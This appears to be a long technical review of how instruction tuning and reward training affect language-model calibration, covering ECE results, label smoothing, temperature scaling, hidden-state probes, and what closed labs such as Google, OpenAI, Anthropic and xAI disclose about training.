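*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that reward training preserved existing overconfidence on decision tasks too. Models trained with GRPO were about 3% more accurate than those with supervised training, but their confidence stayed clustered near 100%, as it had been in the starting model. Supervised training gave more reliable confidence.

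### Comparisons of base and finished models

Many other studies compare only the base and finished versions of a model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compared both versions of six models, and also tested the finished versions without their chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's.

Average ECE on MMLU was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the finished models without the template, and 0.220 with it. Post-training therefore added 13.1 percentage points, and the template added another 2.7. The paper attributes the 13.1 points to instruction tuning, but it tested the models as their developers released them, so that figure includes the effects of every post-training stage.

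The averages also hide a difference between families.

| Model | ECE added by post-training | ECE added by the chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.197 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.074 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.322 | 0.038 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.120 | 0.023 |

The template accounts for about half of the increase in the two Llama models, while training accounts for at least three quarters of it in the other four. The template matters even more for Llama 3.1 70B's stated percentages, whose ECE was 0.173 in the base model, 0.214 after post-training and 0.414 once the researchers added the template. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, adding the template lowered this ECE from 0.649 to 0.513.

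A finished model's confidence can also depend on how the prompt is worded. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to rewording than the base version. A model that gives the same answer six times to one wording may give a different answer to a paraphrase, so repeating a single wording can overstate its confidence. Taking one sample from each of six paraphrases made the variation among answers a better guide to which ones were right. Llama 2's chat version went through both instruction tuning and RLHF, so this comparison can't separate their effects either.

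### What open releases show stage by stage

The Allen Institute releases versions of its models from different stages of training, which makes them well suited to this question. Several studies of such releases found the largest changes at instruction tuning, but they did not measure calibration.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested OLMo-2-7B on recalling information from its prompt. The base model failed in 194 of 400 cases, compared with 58 after instruction tuning, 49 after DPO and 48 after training with correctness rewards. According to the paper, such comparisons don't isolate the effect of the training objective, because the data also changes from stage to stage.

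*Represented but misread* comes closer to measuring calibration. It asked models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and some prompts stated what share of the texts were AI-written. Base models adjusted their odds by less than this information justified, and most finished models adjusted them by more. The finished models were also worse on average at telling the two kinds of text apart. In two models with a published version for each training stage, the change in how they judged the texts came during instruction tuning.

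Raw ECE can mislead in comparisons between training stages because it depends on accuracy as well as confidence. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports that Tülu 3.1 8B got 41.5% of MMLU questions right as a base model, 60.4% after instruction tuning and 63.8% after DPO. If the model had been overconfident throughout and its confidence had never changed, its ECE would have fallen by 19 points at instruction tuning and by only 3 at DPO. Instruction tuning can therefore make a model much more confident without raising its ECE, while DPO's smaller accuracy gain would offset less of a rise in confidence. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose by 34 points at instruction tuning and 16 at DPO, a less uneven split.

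### How instruction tuning could do harm

Instruction tuning has the same objective as pretraining, but its datasets are far smaller, and developers often train on them several times. The loss on one example keeps falling until the model gives the answer in the data a probability of 100%. When a model sees thousands of varied questions once each, it can't predict exactly which answer will follow, so its loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often such answers are right. On a second or third pass, it can recognise the question and lower its loss by giving the answer a probability near 100%.

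The results of Zhu and colleagues fit this account. They also tuned LLaMA-7B on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by thousands of volunteers. After one pass through the data, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the untuned LLaMA, but further passes quickly worsened its calibration.

Repetitive data may have a similar effect. OpenAI's GPT-3 produced Alpaca by expanding 175 tasks written by people, so many of its examples resemble each other. Zhu and colleagues compared equal-sized samples of Alpaca and OpenAssistant and found that Alpaca's answers were more alike in meaning and did more harm to calibration. They admit that their explanation is mostly intuition. Alpaca is also synthetic, unlike OpenAssistant, and this comparison can't separate the two causes.

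In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) tuned three base models on three instruction sets, without reward training. The table shows ECE on MMLU after ordinary instruction tuning and after tuning with label smoothing, a remedy explained below.

| Instruction set | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134, 0.094 | 0.113, 0.073 | 0.343, 0.125 |
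| Tülu 3 mixture | 0.096, 0.028 | 0.050, 0.012 | 0.341, 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071, 0.014 | 0.038, 0.016 | 0.353, 0.016 |

With ordinary tuning, Alpaca again gave Mistral and Llama the worst calibration. Accuracy differed by only two or three points between instruction sets, too little to explain the gaps in ECE. Like Alpaca, OpenHermes consists largely of model-written answers, which suggests that Alpaca's narrowness affects calibration more than its synthetic origin does.

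The choice of instruction-tuning data hardly changed Gemma's calibration. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.35 with every dataset, while Llama's was as low as 0.038. Gemma was also about 11 percentage points less accurate than Llama, but that could explain only a third of the gap in ECE. So two developers could run the same instruction tuning on their own base models and get very different calibration.

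Huang and colleagues suggest that tuning makes a network's internal features overlap more. They cite a mathematical limit on how far calibration can degrade on unfamiliar questions, and this limit loosens as the features become less distinct. A looser limit allows more error but doesn't guarantee it, so the argument makes their explanation plausible without proving it.

Another possible cause is training on facts the model hasn't learned. If a base model gives an answer a 10% chance and a training example states it flatly, instruction tuning teaches the model to assert the answer despite its low probability. Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that models learned unfamiliar facts slowly during fine-tuning, and made more mistakes about previously learned facts as they did so. The experiment didn't measure calibration. The risk is greatest when a stronger model writes the examples, as happened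 with much of Olmo 3's data, because those examples are likely to contain facts the student model hasn't learned.

Xie and colleagues found a related problem in mathematics. Supervised training on the dataset's worked solutions cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy on grade-school problems from 92.5% to 83.1%. Training it instead on its own correct solutions raised accuracy to 94.6%. They attribute the difference to reasoning style, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar facts, but it shows that the source of the examples can matter as much as the training objective.

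### Confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

Instruction tuning usually introduces the chat format, which gives the model the assistant's role, so the assistant's replies count as its own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested whether this makes a model more confident in those answers. The researchers placed each of the four options to an MMLU question either in the assistant's earlier reply or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely that option was to be right.

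All six models were more confident, on every measure, when the answer was presented as their own. A tendency to agree with users would have had the opposite effect. The table gives the six models' average ECE. The last column is the column before it minus the average improvement.

| How the model gives its confidence | Base model | Finished model, own answer | Finished model, user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
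| Probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Words, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Presenting the answer as the user's closes about half of the calibration gap between base and finished models when confidence is measured by the probability of "true", and most of it when confidence is given as a percentage. When confidence is given in words, the finished models become better calibrated than the base models. The effect also appeared on open-ended questions and in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whose ECE was 8 to 11 points lower when the answer was presented as the user's.

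Much of this improvement comes from lower confidence overall. Three of every four options were wrong, so anything that made the models less confident would have reduced their ECE. A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the totals averaged between 198% and 315% for its own answers, depending on the measure, and between 135% and 243% for the user's.

The effect varies by model. For stated percentages, changing the speaker moved ECE by 0.35 for Qwen3 30B but only 0.02 for Llama 3.1 70B. Asking each model about its own answers will therefore make Qwen look worse relative to Llama than presenting the same answers as a user's. The experiment doesn't show which training stage creates the effect, because reward training also uses the chat format and could strengthen it.

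### Changing how instruction tuning is done

Label smoothing changes the model's training target. Ordinary training treats the next token in the data as 100% certain. With a smoothing rate of 0.1, the target gives that token 90% and spreads the other 10% evenly over the whole vocabulary. The loss is then lowest when the model gives the token about 90%, and it rises if the model goes higher.

In the runs by Huang and colleagues, smoothing lowered ECE on MMLU for all nine combinations of model and instruction set, and accuracy changed by about a point at most. Gemma improved the most, and its ECE fell from 0.353 to 0.016 with OpenHermes. But smoothing discourages near-certainty whether the model is right or wrong, so the lower ECE needn't mean better discrimination.

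Smoothing did little for the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Huang and colleagues prove that a network with narrow layers and a large vocabulary can't concentrate its probability as sharply on one token. This makes it less prone to overconfidence, and smoothing can't correct underconfidence. Gemma 2 2B is also small and has an even larger vocabulary, but smoothing helped it a lot. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to a design feature that caps the scores used to compute its probabilities, which by their analysis lets a small model become overconfident.

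LoRA limits how much tuning can change the model. Instead of changing a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers, it can train two blocks of 4,096 by 8, or about 65,000 numbers in total, and add their product to the original. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, models tuned this way were better calibrated than fully tuned ones on all three tasks. Further passes through the data often changed their ECE by only about 0.001, while the fully tuned models' calibration got visibly worse.

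### How far the results can be reconciled

Part of the disagreement comes from using the term "supervised training" for two different things. Xie and colleagues trained a model on the same kinds of questions they later tested it on, with correct answers as targets, and also trained it to judge its own answers. Zhu and colleagues trained on general requests and then tested on MMLU and Wikipedia. A next-token objective should calibrate a model on material like its training data, but there is much less reason to expect good calibration on other material.

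*Represented but misread* demonstrates this by adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to an otherwise identical instruction set. The model got better at recognising AI-written text in newspapers and textbooks, but in chat it tended to mistake AI messages for human ones and vice versa.

The model's starting confidence also matters, because a model that is already nearly certain can't become much more confident. In Leng and colleagues' experiments, instruction-tuned models already stated very high confidence, and PPO added only about a point. Damani and colleagues found a similar result when they applied correctness rewards to OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, whose ECE on unrelated questions was 0.48 both before and after training. Adding accuracy to ECE gives an average stated confidence of about 96% before training and 99% after.

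Correctness rewards did more harm where a model's confidence had more room to rise. In the *CALIBER* experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model's average confidence on graduate-level science rose from about 78% to nearly 100%, by the same calculation. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that overconfidence follows from the structure of this kind of reward training. If so, reward training may seem harmless in one study only because earlier training had already done the same damage.

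This doesn't explain why Zhu and colleagues disagree with Nakkiran and colleagues about instruction tuning itself. One possible reason is that they measured different things. Instruction tuning could distort the probability of the letter "B" on a multiple-choice question without much changing how often a model gives each answer in full sentences. Another possible reason is that Zephyr and the Alpaca version of LLaMA were trained on different examples. The evidence on PPO also conflicts. Van Niekerk and colleagues found that PPO raised the ECE of token probabilities in two small models, though the models' accuracy also fell.

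Researchers could test these explanations on Olmo 3 by measuring token probability, sampling confidence and stated confidence on the same questions at each published stage, with accuracy held equal. They could use the RL-Zero versions, which skip instruction tuning, to see how correctness rewards affect a base model. Even a clear result might not apply to other families, since Gemma and Llama differed so much after tuning on identical instruction sets.

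## Whether training destroys a model's sense of its own uncertainty or only hides it

The remedy for an overconfident model depends on whether the model still has the information that separates its right answers from its wrong ones, whichever training stage caused the overconfidence. If it does, the problem is only in how the model expresses its confidence. A developer can then correct it with little effort by rescaling the confidence or by asking for it differently, for example by presenting the answer as the user's. If training has erased the information, the developer has to retrain the model.

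Suppose a calibrated base model assigns a probability of 60% to its answer to one question and 80% to its answer to another. With the reward gap of 1 and the β of 0.5 from the earlier RLHF example, training raises these figures to 92% and 97%. The model is now overconfident, but the second answer still ranks above the first. If the reward instead favours only the first answer, the figures become 92% and 80%. The order is now wrong, and nobody could recover the original order from these two figures alone.

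### One correction for every answer

The simplest way to look for surviving information is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularised for neural networks in 2017. It replaces the probability p of each option with

p^(1/T) ÷ (the sum of the same power over all options),

where T is the temperature. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. Developers usually choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a set of questions with known answers, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) explain in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*.

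On questions with two options, a temperature of 2.5 has this effect:

| Original confidence | 60% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence at T = 2.5 | 54% | 71% | 86% |

If the model was right 54%, 71% and 86% of the time at these three levels, this one number makes it perfectly calibrated. The answers stay in the same order of confidence, so AUROC doesn't change.

With more than two options, temperature scaling preserves the order of the options within each question but can change how questions rank by confidence. In a four-option example from *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025), one case has probabilities of 45%, 40%, 10% and 5%, and another has 40% for its top option and 20% for each of the rest. A temperature of 0.3 raises the top options to 59% and 77%, so the second case now has the higher confidence. Platt scaling avoids this by passing the confidence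 number through one rising curve. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a test of models on questions about medical images, Platt scaling left every AUROC unchanged.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gave early evidence that a single temperature can be enough to correct miscalibration. The RLHF models it studied looked very miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests. Using the same temperature for all three matters because a separate correction for each test could have hidden differences between them.

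If training only sharpens a model's probabilities, adjusting the temperature can undo the change exactly. Suppose the reward for each answer is k times the logarithm of its probability in the reference model. The RLHF formula then makes π(y) proportional to π_ref(y)^(1 + k/β), so training raises every probability to the same power. If that power is 2.5, a temperature of 2.5 reverses it. But real rewards also depend on things like tone and length, and no single temperature can undo their effects. Kadavath and colleagues called their test a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that a temperature can't repair.

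*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than their probabilities, which the team estimated from ten samples per question. This suggested that a model could still state uncertainty that no longer showed in its sampled answers. However, the team also measured how much accuracy improved as they dropped the least confident answers. By that measure, stated confidence was sometimes worse than the sampled probabilities, notably for Claude 1 and the chat version of Llama 2.

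### Reading confidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look for uncertainty inside the model instead of in its output. They train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's hidden states (the lists of numbers the network computes for each token) to predict whether its answer will be right. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) applied probes after the question but before the first word of the answer, in models from three open families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on trivia also worked on other sets of knowledge questions, and predicted success better than the models' own stated predictions did. When a model replied "I don't know", the probe's score tended to be low.

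Similar probes work for programming. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's first attempt at a task would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, so some of the probe's success could come from recognising long, hard tasks.

A probe may learn which questions are hard rather than detect the model's own uncertainty about an answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined this in models that pass text through the same layers several times. Among responses that had not yet stated an answer after 48 tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, but surface features did about as well across questions. The hidden states still carried some extra signal in comparisons between two answers to the same question, where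 difficulty can't help.

A probe that works in a finished model also doesn't show how much information the base model had. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and finished models directly. They subtracted the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones and used the resulting "truthfulness direction" as a probe. They trained each probe on five sets of simple statements, such as statements about which country a city is in, and tested it on a sixth.

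Probes trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B classified statements as true or false from the finished version's hidden states with 81% to 99% accuracy, always within four percentage points of probes trained on the finished version itself. Adding the base version's truth direction to those hidden states switched the finished version's replies between "true" and "false" about as effectively as adding its own truth direction. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern.

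The method can detect changes caused by training. The base model's refusal direction made the post-trained Llama refuse only 8% of harmless requests, while the post-trained model's own direction made it refuse all of them. Post-training therefore changed how the model represents refusal much more than how it represents truth.

But Du and colleagues supplied the statements themselves, and a model can more easily recognise that a statement is false than doubt an answer it has just written. They also tested whether the change in confidence came from "entropy neurons", which raise or lower a model's overall certainty without changing which token is most likely. These neurons were largely the same before and after training, so they can't explain the change.

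### Recovering the base model's calibration

The best evidence that a model's sense of its own uncertainty survives training comes from tests on models' own answers. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence in answers from three finished models in several ways. These included the finished model's average token probability, with and without a temperature fitted on known answers, and the average probability that the base model gave to the same text.

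The researchers also trained a linear map from the finished model's last hidden states to the base model's, then passed the result through the base model's output layer. They trained the map only on pairs of hidden states, without labels for which answers were right. The table gives ECE and then Brier score on TriviaQA.

| Model | Own probability | Own probability, with temperature | Linear map | Base model |
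|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173, 0.209 | 0.023, 0.170 | 0.039, 0.185 | 0.031, 0.172 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.341, 0.312 | 0.090, 0.185 | 0.139, 0.192 | 0.112, 0.179 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.212, 0.247 | 0.029, 0.194 | 0.031, 0.197 | 0.027, 0.195 |

The map recovered most of the base model's calibration in all three families, which would be hard to explain if training had destroyed the information about uncertainty. Differences in accuracy can't explain the recovery, because every column is calculated from the same answers.

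The temperature column may be even better evidence. For Llama and Olmo, fitting one number, the temperature, brought the Brier score to within 0.002 of the base model's. When ECE is this low, the rest of the Brier score mostly reflects discrimination, which is how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. So the finished models' own probabilities seem to discriminate about as well as the base models' do.

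On MMLU, the hidden states may contain more information about uncertainty than the output does. The map had a lower Brier score than the better of two temperature corrections for Llama (0.150 against 0.180) and Olmo (0.177 against 0.190), but not for Qwen (0.166 against 0.162).

The miscalibration also remained reversible after each training stage. Olmo 2's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.163 after instruction tuning to 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after correctness rewards. Applying the map lowered these values to 0.058, 0.027 and 0.031.

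The method is limited by the calibration of the base model it copies. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, ECE was between 0.25 and 0.34 after applying the map, compared with 0.23 to 0.32 for the base models. The method also requires the finished model's hidden states and the base model's output layer, so outsiders can't apply it to GPT, Claude or Gemini.

A developer can also train a model to express the uncertainty it still represents internally. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that rewarding this made expressed uncertainty match internal uncertainty more closely in several model families. It notes a trade-off with ordinary calibration, since a model can faithfully express an internal confidence that is wrong.

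### Evidence that something is lost

A single correction can't calibrate a model in every subject if its miscalibration differs between subjects. Suppose a model states 90% for every answer but is right 80% of the time in history and 50% in chemistry. Rescaling 90% to 65% gives an ECE of zero on an equal mix of the two, but it leaves the model 15 points underconfident in history and 15 points overconfident in chemistry.

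In the *BaseCal* experiments, Tan and colleagues fitted a temperature for Llama on one set of questions and used it on another. ECE was on average 0.089 higher than on the original set, whereas the linear map carried over with almost no change. The temperature's failure is therefore poor evidence that information was lost, because the hidden states still held information that adjusting a single number couldn't recover.

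Probes that transfer from trivia to other knowledge questions may not transfer as easily to less similar tasks. A probe that relies partly on surface features could fail on a task where those features mean something else. Such a failure also wouldn't show whether the model lacks information about its uncertainty or represents it differently for each task.

The stated confidence of some models barely separates right answers from wrong ones. In the medical study, it had an AUROC of 0.56 for one Qwen model and 0.60 for another. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) reports 0.559 for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model on 1,500 SimpleQA questions. Rescaling cannot make such a weak signal useful. But the same model's sampling confidence, which is based on how consistently it answers, had an AUROC of 0.825, so its answers still carried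 information that was missing from its stated confidence.

Sampling confidence can also be inconsistent, which raises doubts about whether a model has a single inner confidence. Matta and colleagues used two-step questions, such as finding who directed a film and then where that person was born. Giving the model the answer to the first step can only make the rest easier. Yet in 31% of cases, its sampling confidence was lower on the remaining step than on the whole question. Either the model's beliefs are inconsistent or repeated sampling doesn't measure them properly.

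The same team reports one of the few comparisons of discrimination before and after RLHF, using Llama 3.1 70B and Nemotron, Nvidia's RLHF-trained version. Calibration error for sampling confidence, measured with squared gaps, improved from 0.365 to 0.325 after RLHF. But AUROC, which measures how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, fell from 0.591 to 0.498, no better than chance.

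The comparison used only 200 questions, too few to be strong evidence of loss. If a fifth of the answers were right, each AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.05, so chance could explain the drop. If the Llama in the comparison was the base version, instruction tuning could also be responsible. According to the paper's abstract, RLHF even improves usefulness, a category that includes discrimination.

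Other comparisons are mixed. Tian and colleagues found that, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama, RLHF generally worsened ECE and reduced the accuracy gained by dropping doubtful answers. Xie and colleagues found little change after GRPO and a small drop after DPO, but their starting model had already been through reward training. RLCR made stated confidence better at separating correct from incorrect answers, but that doesn't show whether it uncovered information the model already had or taught it something new.

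Training a model on its own confidence does not reliably recover calibration either. When van Niekerk and colleagues did this with a Qwen2.5 7B reasoning model, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 54% to 59%, but ECE fell only from 0.429 to 0.419. The method rewards confident answers, so it can do little to correct a model that is confident in its wrong answers.

### The comparison that would settle it

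Comparing discrimination, rather than ECE, between a base model and its finished version on the same questions would settle whether training destroys the model's sense of its own uncertainty or only hides it. Overstating every answer's confidence by the same amount leaves AUROC, a measure of discrimination, unchanged. Calibration can also improve while discrimination gets worse, as it did with Nemotron, and *CALIBER* warns that training methods which improve only one can worsen the other.

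*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) reports that, across 14 chat models and five multiple-choice tests, the probability a model gave its chosen answer helped predict whether that answer was right, especially in the more accurate models. Some information about uncertainty therefore survives training, but without results for the base versions of these models, we can't tell how much training removed.

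A full comparison should use exact probabilities, because rounding can make information the model still has look lost. In the six-model MMLU study, the finished Gemma 3 4B scored as it would if it gave nearly 100% to almost every answer it chose. Even then, the difference between 99.9% on one answer and 99.999% on another could be meaningful. On questions with two options, rescaling with a temperature of 5 would turn these probabilities into 80% and 91%.

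The comparison should also include a probe of the models' hidden states. If AUROC from the output is as high in the finished model as in the base model, rescaling is enough. If it falls but the probe does equally well on both models, training has hidden the information from the output, and recovering it requires access to the model's internals. If the probe also does worse on the finished model, the information is probably gone, or at least no longer in a form a simple probe can detect.

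Post-training also changes which questions a model gets right, and a different mix of easy and hard mistakes can change AUROC by itself. The versions before and after post-training should therefore score both their own answers and a shared fixed set, as in the *BaseCal* experiments. Researchers would need to repeat the test in several families, because Qwen2.5 recovered less of its calibration than Llama or Olmo did.

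## What can be inferred about a closed model family's training

Outsiders can't run that comparison on closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, because the developers keep the weights private and everyone else can only send prompts and read the replies. Researchers have to infer why one family is better calibrated than another from how the finished models behave and what the labs choose to publish.

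### Why one gap can't be traced to one choice

Two labs' models differ in pretraining data, size, instruction tuning, rewards and length of reasoning, and often in system prompts and safety filters. The gap between their scores is the combined effect of all seven. Even if each had only two settings, there would be 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and comparing two finished models covers two of them.

Knowing one of the training choices doesn't necessarily help, because its effect can depend on the others. For example, in experiments by Huang and colleagues, the same instruction tuning left Gemma 2 2B far worse calibrated than Llama 3 8B. The effect of rewards could also depend on the base model. Suppose labs X and Y start from different base models, and only Y penalises wrong answers during training. The table gives invented hallucination rates for the models they release and for two that nobody sees.

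| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| X's base model | 60% (released) | 50% |
| Y's base model | 80% | 30% (released) |

The penalty makes a difference of 10 points on one base model and 50 on the other. The released models are 30 points apart, so even someone who knew about the penalty would misjudge its effect by attributing the whole gap to it.

Some calibration differences don't come from training. Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as several working together, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam of 0.19 for the single agent and 0.26 for the group. (This measure resembles ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more.) One model name can also cover different sets of weights. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says its comparison scores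 for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch.

### What the labs disclose

The four leading closed labs publish different things, and none publishes enough for outsiders to reconstruct its training.

| Lab | Base model | Rewards | Teaching the model to abstain | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Names the earlier model each update is "based on" | Lists kinds of data | No method in the Gemini 3 Pro or 3.1 Pro card | Accuracy and rates of declining, in a separate study |
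| OpenAI | Private | Describes reinforcement learning in general terms | A principle in the Model Spec | Calibration plots for GPT-4, hallucination rates for GPT-5 models |
| Anthropic | Private | Names its constitution as the target of post-training | A principle in the constitution | Right, wrong and declined answers for successive models |
| xAI | Private for recent models | Describes a penalty for undesirable behaviour | No method in the Grok 4.20 card | Calibration error for Grok 4 and 4.20 |

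Google describes its rewards only briefly. The post-training data for Gemini 3 Pro included instruction-tuning, reinforcement-learning and human-preference data, and Google also lists "human and critic feedback" among its safety measures. It doesn't say which answers the critic feedback favoured, so a reader can't tell whether "I don't know" was rewarded more than a wrong guess. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than ninety pages long, and its section on model training is about one page.

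Google also trains on data from people's use of its products. This could affect calibration if users reward confident answers, but the *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave the company a score of zero for disclosing the main sources of this data.

xAI comes closest to describing a relevant reward. During training, a language model judges how severe any undesirable behaviour is, and the reward falls accordingly. This happens both in exercises designed to provoke the behaviour and as a general penalty across other tasks. xAI counts overconfidence among the harmful tendencies it tests for, but it doesn't describe a penalty for overconfidence in particular.

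The newer Grok cards describe the stages of training in more detail, and mainly show how many things change in one release. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published under the company's new trading name, give the same pretraining cutoff, January 2026. Grok 4.6 also extends Grok 4.5, so the two probably share a pretrained model. But for Grok 4.6 the company ran a longer stage of supplemental training with a better optimizer, used Grok 4.5 models to write new instruction-tuning examples, and applied reinforcement learning to office work, coding and design. Any of these could have changed its calibration. OpenAI likewise credits GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from pretraining data to grading in reinforcement learning.

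For closed models, published results are easier to find than training methods. OpenAI published hallucination rates for its GPT-5 models on three sets of factual prompts with browsing switched off. Anthropic's figures are the most useful for studying abstention because they separate wrong answers from declined questions. Published calibration errors, like those for Grok, are rare. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no such figures in the recent reports they reviewed.

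Developers of open-weight models disclose a good deal about them by releasing the weights, which anyone can download. Alibaba has published base versions of several Qwen3 models, so researchers can measure their ECE before and after post-training. DeepSeek released the base version of its V3 model in December 2024. A month later it released R1-Zero, which it trained from that base by rewarding correct answers and formatting, without instruction tuning. But weights alone don't reveal how a model was trained. Alibaba reported in 2025 that it trained the smaller Qwen3 models mainly from the outputs of larger ones, so two sizes of Qwen3 can differ in training method as well as size.

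### Google's missing hallucination figures

Mashable's *Google won't say how often Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucinates* (May 2026) criticised Google for leaving hallucination figures out of its model cards when OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), gives scores for thirteen benchmarks, none of which measures abstention or calibration. The model got 40.2% right on one of them, Humanity's Last Exam. The official prompt for that test also asks for a confidence score, so if Google used that prompt, it already has the data to calculate a calibration error.

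A Google spokesperson told Mashable that the company planned to publish more about safety evaluations with the rest of the Gemini 3.5 series, then expected in June. The spokesperson also cited FACTS, Google's factuality benchmark, and said that hallucination rates "have steadily fallen as core model capabilities advance". About three months later, the text of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) still mentioned hallucinations only as a general limitation of such models.

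In December 2025, Google published FACTS results that included how often models declined to answer when they could use a search tool. Gemini 3 Pro declined much less often than GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus or its own predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had therefore measured this low rate about two months before it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which declined far more often than Gemini 3 Pro on AA-Omniscience. It is plausible that Google deliberately corrected the low rate, but the timing doesn't prove it.

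### Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro as a test case

Comparing Gemini 3 Pro with 3.1 Pro gives about as good a basis for inferences about training as a closed model family offers. The same developer released both models within three months, and the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell by 38 points while accuracy barely changed.

Chance can't explain the fall. If both models answered all 6,000 questions, each missed about 2,800, and the standard error of a 50% rate is

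√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 2,800) ≈ 0.009,

or about one percentage point. Even on a tenth of the questions it would be only about three points.

The steady accuracy suggests that the cause came after pretraining, because a new pretraining run would normally change how many facts a model knows. But steady accuracy can also result from two changes that cancel out. Suppose a quarter of the roughly 19 answers per hundred that Gemini 3.1 Pro withheld would have been right. Declining then removed about five right answers, and since the total fell by only one, new knowledge must have added about four.

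Google's documents don't rule this out. The model card for 3.1 Pro doesn't mention what changed in training. It describes the model as "based on" Gemini 3 Pro, but Google uses that phrase loosely, so it doesn't establish that the two models have the same pretrained weights. Gemini 3.8 Flash is "based on" 3.7 Flash, but according to Google DeepMind, the newer model's knowledge extends to March 2026 in some domains and only to January 2025 in others, which is the usual limit for the Gemini 3 family. A robotics model is also "based on" Gemini 3.5 Flash, but Google DeepMind (2026) trained it on additional datasets.

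The model also changed in ways other than guessing less. Google DeepMind reports that its score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, rose from 1.04 to 1.27 on a scale adjusted for human performance, using a mode that reasons at greater length. The model also did better on tests of whether it understands its own situation. The drop in guessing could be a side effect of training for something else, such as better reasoning.

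Gemini 3.1 Pro's improvement over its predecessor seems unlikely to come simply from a private version of the consistency check that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tried on Gemini 3 Pro with SimpleQA. That check removed about 19 wrong answers per hundred questions, but also 10 right ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 18 fewer mistakes per hundred questions than its predecessor and lost only about one right answer. The comparison is rough because the questions were different. Still, 3.1 Pro seems either to separate right answers from wrong ones better than this check does, or to have learned enough new facts to make up for the right answers it withheld.

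Several explanations remain. Google could have added training examples of declining to answer, as Meta did for Llama 3, or penalised wrong answers, or trained a reward model to give higher scores to honest expressions of uncertainty. Any of these would reduce guessing. If Google still offers the older model, outsiders could narrow the list by asking both models the same questions many times. If sampling confidence is the same in both on the questions that only 3.1 Pro declines, its threshold for answering has probably risen. If sampling confidence is lower in 3.1 Pro, the model's confidence has changed too. Neither result would identify the training stage responsible.

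The spokesperson's explanation, that hallucination falls as capability grows, fits these figures poorly. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3 Pro, accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose by more than 14 points, but the hallucination rate stayed at about 88%. The rate then fell by 38 points while accuracy stayed flat. The explanation fits better if "hallucination rate" means wrong answers as a share of all questions, because that share fell from about 55% to 40% between 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro. It could also fit if "core capabilities" means reasoning rather than knowledge.

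### Which evidence deserves more weight

The table ranks five kinds of evidence by how well they isolate the effect of a training choice, with the strongest at the top.

| Evidence | What stays the same | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled training of open models | Everything except one choice | Whether a closed lab made that choice, and whether much larger models respond in the same way |
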